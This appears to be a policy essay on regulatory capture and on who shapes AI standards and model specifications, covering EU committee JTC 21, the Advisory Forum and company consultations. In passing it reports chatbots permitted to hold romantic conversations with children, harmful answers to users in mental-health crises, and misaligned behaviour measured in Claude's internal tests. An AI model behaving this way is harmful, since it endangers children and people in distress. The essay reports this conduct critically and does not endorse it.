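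Advisers with ties to industry can change the result when a vote is close. In February 2005, a panel of 32 advisers considered painkillers that appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks. It voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. *The New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had ties to the makers and had voted nine to one in favor of each drug. Without their votes, the panel would have opposed Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8.

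None of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company may hire experts who already think well of its drugs, so the fee need not have changed anyone's vote. The final policy also differed from the panel's advice, as the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw the drug in April 2005 and Vioxx never returned. The FDA could overrule the panel because the vote was advisory and the agency had its own scientists to assess the evidence. Outsiders could recount the votes because the panel had voted in public and the advisers' ties were on record. They could not do the same for a committee that kept its members' employers confidential.

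### Consumer advocates with staff and legal rights

American electricity companies are often local monopolies, so a state commission sets their prices. A company that wants to charge more brings lawyers, accountants and economists to the hearing, but a household with a few dollars a month at stake has no reason to hire any, as Olson would predict. From the 1970s, many states responded by creating an office of consumer advocate with professional staff and a public budget, funded in some states by a levy on the utilities. The advocate is a party to the case, so she can demand the company's data, question its witnesses, propose a different price and appeal to a court, but she has no vote on the commission.

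In a 2014 study in *Public Choice*, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that commissions in states with one of these advocate offices allowed utilities lower returns for their shareholders, and that households there paid lower rates. If shareholders have $1 billion invested in a utility, each tenth of a percentage point in the allowed return is worth $1 million a year.

Stephen Littlechild's research on Florida shows that an advocate can have this effect by negotiating settlements with utilities. Between 1976 and 2002, settlements that the state's advocate negotiated made up about 30% of the reviews of utilities' earnings but more than three-quarters of the resulting rate reductions, which were worth nearly $4 billion. Some of that money would probably have reached customers anyway, since an advocate with limited staff will choose the cases with the most to gain.

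The comparison between states has a similar weakness. Voters angry about their bills may get both a consumer advocate and a tougher commission, and the advocate could get credit for the commission's work. Lower prices are also not always in the public interest. If shareholders earn too little, a utility may put off replacing old power lines, and customers will have power cuts later. Advocates can pursue lower bills at the expense of reliability, just as companies can pursue profit. Still, the studies measure money that customers kept, which is better evidence than a list of meetings that consumer groups attended.

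The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a closer parallel to a standards committee. It is a private association of state regulators that writes model rules for states to adopt. Each year it appoints consumer representatives and pays some of their travel costs. The representatives can speak at meetings and comment on drafts, but only the regulators vote. Daniel Schwarcz, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, argues from the experience of insurance that such programmes can help prevent capture. His evidence comes from case studies, so it gives no effect size to compare with the figures for electricity.

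A dispute over health insurance rules suggests what such representatives can and can't do. The 2010 health care law requires insurers that sell to individuals to spend at least 80% of premiums on care or refund the difference to customers, and Congress asked the NAIC to write the definitions. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums, spends $78 million on care and pays brokers $5 million in commission. It has spent 78% and owes its customers $2 million. If the definition lets it subtract commissions from premiums first, it has spent $78 million out of $95 million, or 82%, and owes nothing.

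Brokers lobbied hard for that definition, and consumer representatives opposed it. The NAIC's 2010 definitions left commissions in, and the federal health department adopted them. A year later the commissioners narrowly passed a resolution asking the federal government to relieve brokers of the rule, but the department refused. The consumer representatives may have helped to keep commissions in the 2010 definitions, but they had no vote on the resolution, and customers kept their rebates because the department made the final decision. The representatives also depend for their places on the regulators, who help to choose them. Florida's advocate is in a stronger position because the utility commission does not appoint him.

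### The talks on facial recognition

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, invited companies and consumer groups to agree on a voluntary code of conduct for the commercial use of facial recognition. Anyone could take part. The agency hosted the discussions but did not propose rules of its own.

The groups wanted the code to require a company to get a person's consent before using the technology to identify her. The industry side would not agree to this even in the easiest case, where a company that a woman has never heard of photographs her on a public street and finds out her name. In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America, walked out together.

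The remaining participants continued the talks and, in June 2016, produced recommended practices that did not require consent. The walkout took away much of the document's legitimacy and drew attention to a disagreement that a compromise might have hidden. But it gave the companies no reason to concede anything, because they could carry on as before without a code. The Austrian employers who negotiated a minimum wage in 2017 had expected a law if they refused, whereas Congress was not about to pass one on facial recognition.

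Whether this was capture depends on what one compares it with. The NTIA had no earlier rule to weaken, so its policy did not visibly shift. Illinois had required written consent to collect face scans since 2008, and Texas had a similar rule. If state law represents the public interest, the recommendations fell short, and the immediate cause was the companies' refusal. But legislators in two states do not settle what the public interest is, and companies that refuse to make a voluntary promise have not necessarily corrupted anybody. The problem was more likely that the process gave the companies everything they wanted if the talks failed.

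The law in Illinois achieved more than the talks because it gives residents a right to sue, which no company on a committee could veto. Facebook, which had used facial recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, later paid $650 million to settle a case under the law.

### Which safeguards mattered

Having a vote gave outsiders less influence than supporters of reserved seats might hope. The dental board's consumer member could vote but took no part in the inquiry, and Florida's advocate helped win large rate cuts without a vote. Votes mattered more to the industry, because the dentists' majority let them act without persuading anyone else. An industry majority is therefore worth preventing, as the packed meeting over plastic conduit also suggests.

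Money mattered when it paid for people who could challenge a company's figures and the people they were watching could not withdraw it. A travel grant gets a representative to the meeting, but it does not pay for an actuary to check how a definition would affect rebates. Control of the first draft was decisive in the boiler case, because Hardin helped write the question and then wrote the answer. It probably mattered in North Carolina too, where one dentist ran the inquiry that led to the letters. A consumer advocate on an AI committee might reasonably give up her vote for the right to commission her own test and attach the results to the draft.

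Disclosure did not stop anyone from voting on Bextra or Vioxx, but it let outsiders see how much the ties might have mattered. In the boiler case, the lack of disclosure protected James for four years. Disclosure works best when somebody can act on what it reveals, as the FDA could but the groups in the NTIA talks could not.

In every case where the industry lost, an outside body (a court, the FDA or the federal health department) made the final decision. This is the strongest pattern in the evidence, but the choice of cases exaggerates it. The dental board is famous because the Federal Trade Commission sued it, and a board that nobody sued would leave no such record. Outside bodies can also fail, and Alito noted that critics had accused the Federal Trade Commission of capture.

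The European Commission can refuse to give legal effect to an AI standard that vendors have weakened. To use that power well, it would need to notice missing tests as well as bad clauses. A missing test is much easier to notice if someone on the committee has the staff to propose it and the right to report that the others rejected it.

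## Who sits on the bodies that write AI safety standards

Noticing that a test is missing from a standard takes someone who follows the drafts closely and doesn't work for a company that would rather leave the test out. In Europe, that person would need a place on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards. Neither organisation publishes a list of who sits on the committee.

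National standards bodies send delegations to the committee's plenary meetings and appoint experts to its five working groups, which cover strategy, operations such as risk management, engineering, social and ethical questions, and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consumer, union and small-business organisations attended, along with Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights charity 5Rights. A few non-profit groups, including SaferAI, came as members of national delegations.

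### How a draft moves through the committee

A standard often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies then submit their internal policies. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. The closer the standard is to a company's existing policy, the less the company has to change.

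The planned standard on bias shows how framing can affect what a standard covers. In ETUC's summary, the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording would clearly cover a hiring tool that turned away older applicants if the vendor or employer had specified that it should not. It does not mention bias that only the applicants object to. The summary presents bias unwanted by the provider and deployer as one kind the standard includes, so the full text may go further, but a delegate representing applicants would want to question the phrase early.

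When a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies open it to public comment. In some countries the comment period ends before the European deadline. The working group then goes through the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. Comments can take months to resolve. In late 2025 the experts writing the risk management standard were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

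EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the AI Act to reach public comment, which closed on 22 January 2026. Its history suggests that large companies do not always get the standard they want. An expert who sits on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to applicants against its own profits. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for this purpose, and the working group wrote a separate text. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

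### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But a year earlier, it had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

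| Count | People covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people | Searches of LinkedIn and other public pages | 38% companies, 17% consultancies, 16% universities and think tanks, 9% civil society |
| European Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts | No official figures | Industry in the majority |
| Questionnaire of March 2025, cited by the European Commission in February 2026 | Experts in the working groups | Answers about nationality, gender and the interests they represent | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents above half |

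The questionnaire went out only two months after the Commission described industry as the majority, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference. The way consultants were classified might explain it. Corporate Europe Observatory classed all 24 consultants in its count as industry, but many consultants answering a questionnaire would probably call themselves independent, especially if they work alone.

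The same 143 people could produce both results. Excluding company staff and consultants leaves 65 people, or 45%. If all 65 count as non-industry, adding seven of the 24 consultants would bring that side to 72 people, a majority, and adding all 24 would bring it to 62%. The two headline figures may therefore differ mainly in how a few dozen people are classified, which matters because a consultant's client could be a vendor.

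Both methods could also have missed people unevenly. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention their committee membership online, because it can win them business, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias. The questionnaire came from the committee's Inclusiveness Task Group, which a union representative chairs, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it. For example, if 110 of 200 experts worked for industry, and 30% of them replied compared with 50% of the others, industry would make up 55% of the experts but only 42% of the replies (33 of 78). The Commission's reply does not include a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

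Nobody can settle the matter from the membership list either because, according to the Commission, it gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore cannot verify its sample, and the Commission cannot verify the questionnaire.

Some national bodies publish more about their own AI committees, which develop national positions. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society makes up 4% of the French committee and holds two of the 89 seats on the British one. These figures are stronger evidence than the sample of 143 because they come from published lists, but they cover only three countries, all of which chose to publish.

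A headcount also gives too much weight to members who rarely take part. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that, of the dozens or more listed members, about twenty follow the work and at most five write the standards. If those five come from large companies, a committee with a non-industry majority could still produce a draft written by industry, though that alone would not be capture.

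### Four organisations that have a place but no vote

The European Commission gives these yearly averages for EU grants to the four interest organisations that EU law recognises in standards work:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
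| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Appears mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness Task Group |

The grants cover standards of every kind, from machinery to toys. If an experienced specialist costs €120,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for about three people, and they cannot spend all their time on AI. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining members' feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. A June 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of people who understand standards.

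Leading a working group may give SBS more influence than the vote it lacks. The group it leads wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard, and is responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the law. The group's leader has a large part in judging when the members have reached consensus. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the editor of EN 18286 worked for Microsoft and had also edited the international standard that the large companies preferred. Both people had influence, and telling who used it more effectively would require comparing the successive drafts.

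Groups outside the four have to join through a national standards body. In its January 2025 response, the European Commission pointed to this route to answer complaints about secrecy, since anyone who registers can ask to take part and see the documents. But Guido De Jongh, an adviser to ETUC, told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that membership fees keep non-commercial groups out (EESC, 2026). A member of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents had taken nine months. With the same delay, a charity that heard about a draft when it opened for comment would not see the documents until after the vote.

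### One company in several delegations

Corporate Europe Observatory identified four Microsoft employees on JTC 21, and Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. According to the organisation's sources, a multinational may pay a consultant to take part in countries where it has no office to join through. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from an expert in another country who worked for the same company.

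Employees of one company who speak for different countries may agree because they know the same facts. Corporate Europe Observatory also relied heavily on interviews, many of them anonymous, so it is hard to say how often this practice changes a text. But a working group chair who hears five countries agree may take it for consensus. If the membership list showed each member's employer, she could see whether all five speakers worked for one company.

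A company's influence may also be less direct. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a position without enthusiasm. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a plenary at the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. Asked about the Dublin meeting, the European Commission said that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university had hosted the next meeting. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence of influence, but it does show which members can afford to do so.

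### The decision to speed up drafting

By October 2025 the standards were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional steps. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

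Skipping the vote affects outsiders because JTC 21 then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If a disability charity pointed out that a test of a hiring tool ignores applicants who use screen readers, JTC 21 would still publish the standard without fixing the test, even if everybody who read the comment agreed. If the Commission cited that standard, companies could rely on it until the committee finished the revision.

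Choosing people who were already active made sense if the aim was speed, because newcomers would have needed time to learn the drafts. It also favoured organisations that could afford to be active. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the four recognised organisations and that the working groups would still see every draft. The consumer body ANEC holds that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

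People disagree about why the drafts were late. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC, and the working group on datasets was still asking for contributions. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had slowed the European work because they preferred international standards. The cause matters because a shortage of experts would justify a small drafting group, while deliberate delay would be a reason to look carefully at who was in it. The deadline for the six drafts was the end of 2026.

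### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. The Commission replied in August that it held no such documents. By then the organisation had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's papers, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy.

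Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho asked the Commission, among other things, how it could reconcile that statement with the *James Elliott* judgment, in which the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of harmonised standards.

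In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process. It said that seven of its officials had registered as observers on JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also said that its own staff would assess the finished standards, rather than the outside consultants it had often used in other fields. This addresses Corporate Europe Observatory's concern that Ernst & Young, which supplied those consultants, also had people on JTC 21.

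The Commission refused to apply the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to ban vendors' engineers, but a weak reason not to name their employers. ANSI asks American committees to name members' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing the membership would affect the standards bodies' business model.

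Anjinho thought the reply had clarified the Commission's supervision but not the question of openness. In a European Ombudsman letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The court had not ruled on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, which the Commission thought could stay confidential. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

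In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use its means to make the bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The title of the notice she published two days later included that request but not the finding of no maladministration.

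The finding gives JTC 21 only limited support. An ombudsman for EU institutions judges the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so Anjinho did not have to decide whether 55% was the right figure or whether companies had too much influence. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the names of the experts' employers will become public only if the Commission or the standards bodies choose to act, or if the law changes.

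Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standards, with more requirements for transparency and inclusiveness. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. That could take years, and many of the first AI standards may be in use by then.

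*European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, from the University of Birmingham, summarises a plan by Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, to take some subjects away from the standards bodies. Private bodies would still write standards that make products work together, such as a file format for medical scans, or that provide a minimum of health and safety. The Commission would lead the drafting of "common specifications", in a more open process, where a subject is politically contested or a provider's interests conflict with those of the people affected, as with a bias test. But many standards contain both kinds of question, and a company that wanted private bodies to keep a subject would describe it as technical. The Commission told Anjinho in February that it had no plans to write common specifications for the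 AI Act, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The Commission has more control over the Advisory Forum, whose members it selects. It says it chose 174 from more than 700 applicants in industry, universities and civil society. They serve for two years and can be reappointed once. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity are permanent members, as are the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The organisations that write the standards therefore have permanent seats on a body that may comment on their work, while a consumer group needs reappointment to stay beyond two years. Having the standards organisations there has some practical value, because other members can question them directly.

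ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 of the forum's 174 members (21%) as coming from organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL, a legal centre for civil society that has a member on the forum, concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that work for rights and the public interest. But trade associations are often non-profit too, so some of the 36 might speak for industry, and the figure might leave out university researchers who study discrimination. Nobody can tell from the number of non-profits alone whether the Commission achieved the balance that the Act requires.

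The Commission also set up the forum late, in June 2026, though applications had closed in September 2025. In April, 35 organisations and researchers had complained about the wait in ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). They said the Commission had discussed its changes to the AI Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly industry representatives. Because of the delay, the forum had no say while the Commission prepared guidelines on high-risk systems, or while legislators were deciding to postpone the rules for those systems. Missing those months probably hurt civil society more than a few extra seats would have helped it.

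Members first met online on 19 June, as FRA (2026) announced. In early July they had not yet voted to adopt rules of procedure or elect co-chairs. The forum has 174 members, so subgroups will do much of the work, and the rules on who joins them and who drafts their opinions may matter more than the overall balance of members. A subgroup on hiring software with ten vendors and two unions would produce a different opinion from one with six of each. The forum met again in November and discussed AI companions and agents, but that discussion is some way from an opinion that changes a rule.

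### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models came out of a more open process than JTC 21's. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, invited anyone with an interest to take part. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals responded, and the Commission received 430 written submissions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The public could read each draft and knew who was writing it.

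Model providers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not. Corporate Europe Observatory expected these workshops to give companies most of the influence over the content. The AI Office could reply that a voluntary code is of little use if the companies that build the models will not sign it. Because they could refuse to sign, the companies had some bargaining power even without a seat or vote. When the final text appeared in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

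Independent authorship reduces one of the dangers in JTC 21, where a company's employee may edit the text that her employer will have to follow. It does not show how much the authors conceded in the workshops. Comparing successive drafts with each side's published comments would show this better than counting the participants. That comparison is possible for the code, but outsiders could hardly attempt it for a JTC 21 standard.

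Participation narrowed once the code was finished. The companies that signed it meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, whose fourth meeting covered the chapters on copyright and on safety and security, according to the European Commission. This narrower group makes sense for practical questions about forms and deadlines. It is riskier where the code is vague about how thoroughly a company must test a model, because the group could settle on a reading of "appropriate" that lowers the requirement without changing the text. The manufacturer in the American boiler case gained its advantage through an interpretation that few people saw. Minutes detailed enough to show what companies asked and how the AI Office answered would be a simple safeguard. Those answers matter more now that the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for these models, a power it has had since 2 August 2026.

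### International and American committees

The international counterpart of JTC 21 is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National bodies voted on its draft guidance on human oversight of AI systems from November 2025 to February 2026. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies do not vote, but they can do much of the writing. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Huawei vice president chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led several of its working groups. It could identify an editor for seven of the international standards JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the seven had an editor from a company. Europe's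 four recognised organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and Dornier said that attending would double the resources they need. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled international ones, so a group that has the resources for only the European meetings may arrive after others have chosen the definitions.

The US government leaves most standards to private bodies, and a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use those bodies' standards where practical. The government's standards agency, NIST, publishes voluntary guidance on AI and takes part in the private committees. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in February 2026 the centre began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST reserves no seats for affected groups in this work, but its "zero drafts" project, which began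 in 2025, is an attempt to involve more people early. NIST collects ideas from anyone who offers them, writes a preliminary text on a subject such as how to test AI systems or document their training data, and passes it to a private committee to develop. A tenants' group that could not send someone to two years of meetings can still send NIST three pages about the software that screens rental applications. NIST's staff decide how much of it to use, and the committee may later remove it, but the companies on the committee would at least have to start from a text that none of them wrote.

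## Who is consulted when AI companies write model specifications

A company's own staff write the first draft of its model specification and decide when it is finished. In March 2026 OpenAI said that any employee can comment on its Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve each update. The changes respond to public feedback, problems found in testing, new company policies and new products.

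OpenAI describes much of the writing of its Model Spec as translation, in which staff make existing work on behaviour, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. An outsider who joined only for the final approval would therefore arrive late in the process. A nurse reviewing a new passage on health, for example, might find that a policy team had settled its substance months earlier. She would also not see every rule, because the Spec leaves out some finer distinctions in OpenAI's internal policies.

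In its latest revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms, but OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

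In a long critique, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the Spec remains the only source of "root-level" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. He objected that OpenAI had removed passages on loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style. He could spot the change because OpenAI publishes its versions, but the company has no duty to reply.

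Anthropic's staff wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the company sought feedback on the document's values from people in different fields and traditions. In the constitution, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning to Claude and to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, but it has made no comparable promise to doctors, teachers or users.

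Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, after five to six months of work and some consultation with experts. It planned to use the code in training after a six-week public comment period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Despite expert advice, Microsoft and Anthropic differ on one of the most disputed questions. Microsoft states in its draft that its AI is "not conscious", while Anthropic describes itself in its constitution as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

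Google has published policy guidelines for its Gemini app, which are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents and mostly list kinds of output to avoid. Meta's rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Almost any parent or paediatrician would have objected to those passages, but people outside the company could not see the rules before the leak.

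None of these five companies has announced that outsiders will have a seat, a vote or a right to a reasoned reply when it sets the rules for its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people on how its models should behave, and Anthropic ran an experiment with a publicly drafted constitution in 2023. The two companies have separately consulted professions and religious traditions.

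### Clinicians and people in distress

The best-documented consultation with a profession concerns ChatGPT's answers to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who between them have practised in 60 countries. Over a few months, more than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, rated different models' answers or advised on the company's approach. OpenAI used their advice to check and refine its "taxonomies", detailed guides to good and bad answers, and then trained the model to follow them.

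To measure the results, OpenAI estimated how often the model gave unwanted answers in ordinary use, ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

| Topic | Unwanted answers in ordinary use | Acceptable answers in the automated test, before and after | Unwanted answers according to clinicians |
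|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Down 65% | 27%, then 92% | Down 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65% | 77%, then 91% | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | Down about 80% | 50%, then 97% | Down 42% |

The clinicians reported the smallest improvement. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians reported a drop of 39%. The two measures used different conversations and compared the new model with different older ones, so their results need not agree. But a model trained to follow a taxonomy will naturally do well on a test that applies the same taxonomy, and a psychiatrist may notice faults that the taxonomy missed. None of the measures shows whether the people in distress fared better afterwards.

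The clinicians also disagreed with one another, agreeing on whether an answer was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and unanimity. A single seat for psychiatry could therefore lead to quite different rules depending on who held it. In this consultation, OpenAI decided what to do when experts disagreed.

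OpenAI changed the Model Spec as well as the model. The new text made it more explicit that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. Clinicians probably influenced this wording, but OpenAI described the changes as clarifying goals it already had. The company was also under legal pressure, because in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it over his conversations with ChatGPT. An investigator would need the successive drafts and the clinicians' comments on them to separate these influences.

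The clinicians' own words are easier to find in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025. The test uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. Anyone can read the criteria and see, for instance, when the physicians wanted the model to ask a question before answering. But the criteria are for grading models, and OpenAI did not commit in its Model Spec to following them.

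OpenAI chose the members of its network, and no medical association elected them. The 170 who worked on mental health were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. People who have been through a psychotic episode could point out things these clinicians might miss, such as which reassuring phrases sound like part of a conspiracy. In October 2025 OpenAI also set up a council of eight experts on well-being, mostly researchers in psychology, child development and technology. OpenAI stressed that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

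### Religious and philosophical traditions

Anthropic has consulted scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted their views on how good character forms, and said it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting in late March 2026 with about 15 religious thinkers, and another in late April with participants from traditions including Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church.

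Some participants came through personal connections. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, received an email. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, was recommended by a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Both were well qualified, but this method tends to find people who know one another and are comfortable working with technology companies. A rabbi or imam who thinks that no machine should give moral advice would be less likely to be invited or to accept.

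Believers did not authorise anyone to speak for them either. This matters little if Anthropic wants ideas about how people learn to resist temptation, but much more on subjects such as abortion or end-of-life care, where members of one church can disagree with each other as sharply as with outsiders. Anthropic could easily mistake a theologian's view for that of her religion, making her the kind of accidental representative Salkin describes.

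One idea from the talks did lead to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against her values. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before a consequential action, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. Comparing the tool with one that returned an irrelevant sentence would help to separate the two effects.

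The experiment is good evidence that an outside conversation can affect Anthropic's research, but not that one has changed the constitution. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so the meetings in March and April cannot have shaped that version. People it consulted earlier may have influenced the text, but its account does not identify any passage that changed because of them. Anthropic hopes the newer talks "might inform" the constitution's content, and plans to speak to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

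Some critics suspect companies of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral seriousness to improve their reputations. Green told Scientific American that the staff he met seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if they were not. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests focusing less on whether executives mean what they say and more on what they do and what their business model rewards. She also worries that religious language around AI can encourage a tribal mentality and make leaders easier to obey.

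Véliz's standard is more useful because a sincere company can still ignore what it hears. Green recalled that people at his meeting were interested in listening but unsure what to do with the information. If Anthropic published a summary of each group's advice and its response, outsiders could judge its actions without guessing at its motives.

### Rules for a role or a field

A theologian who comments on a general constitution has to think about everything a chatbot might do. Some researchers would divide the task by asking what people expect of an AI in a particular role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against aligning AI with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole, on the grounds that preferences capture people's values poorly, that some values cannot be measured on a single scale, and that the standard theory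 of rational choice cannot identify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

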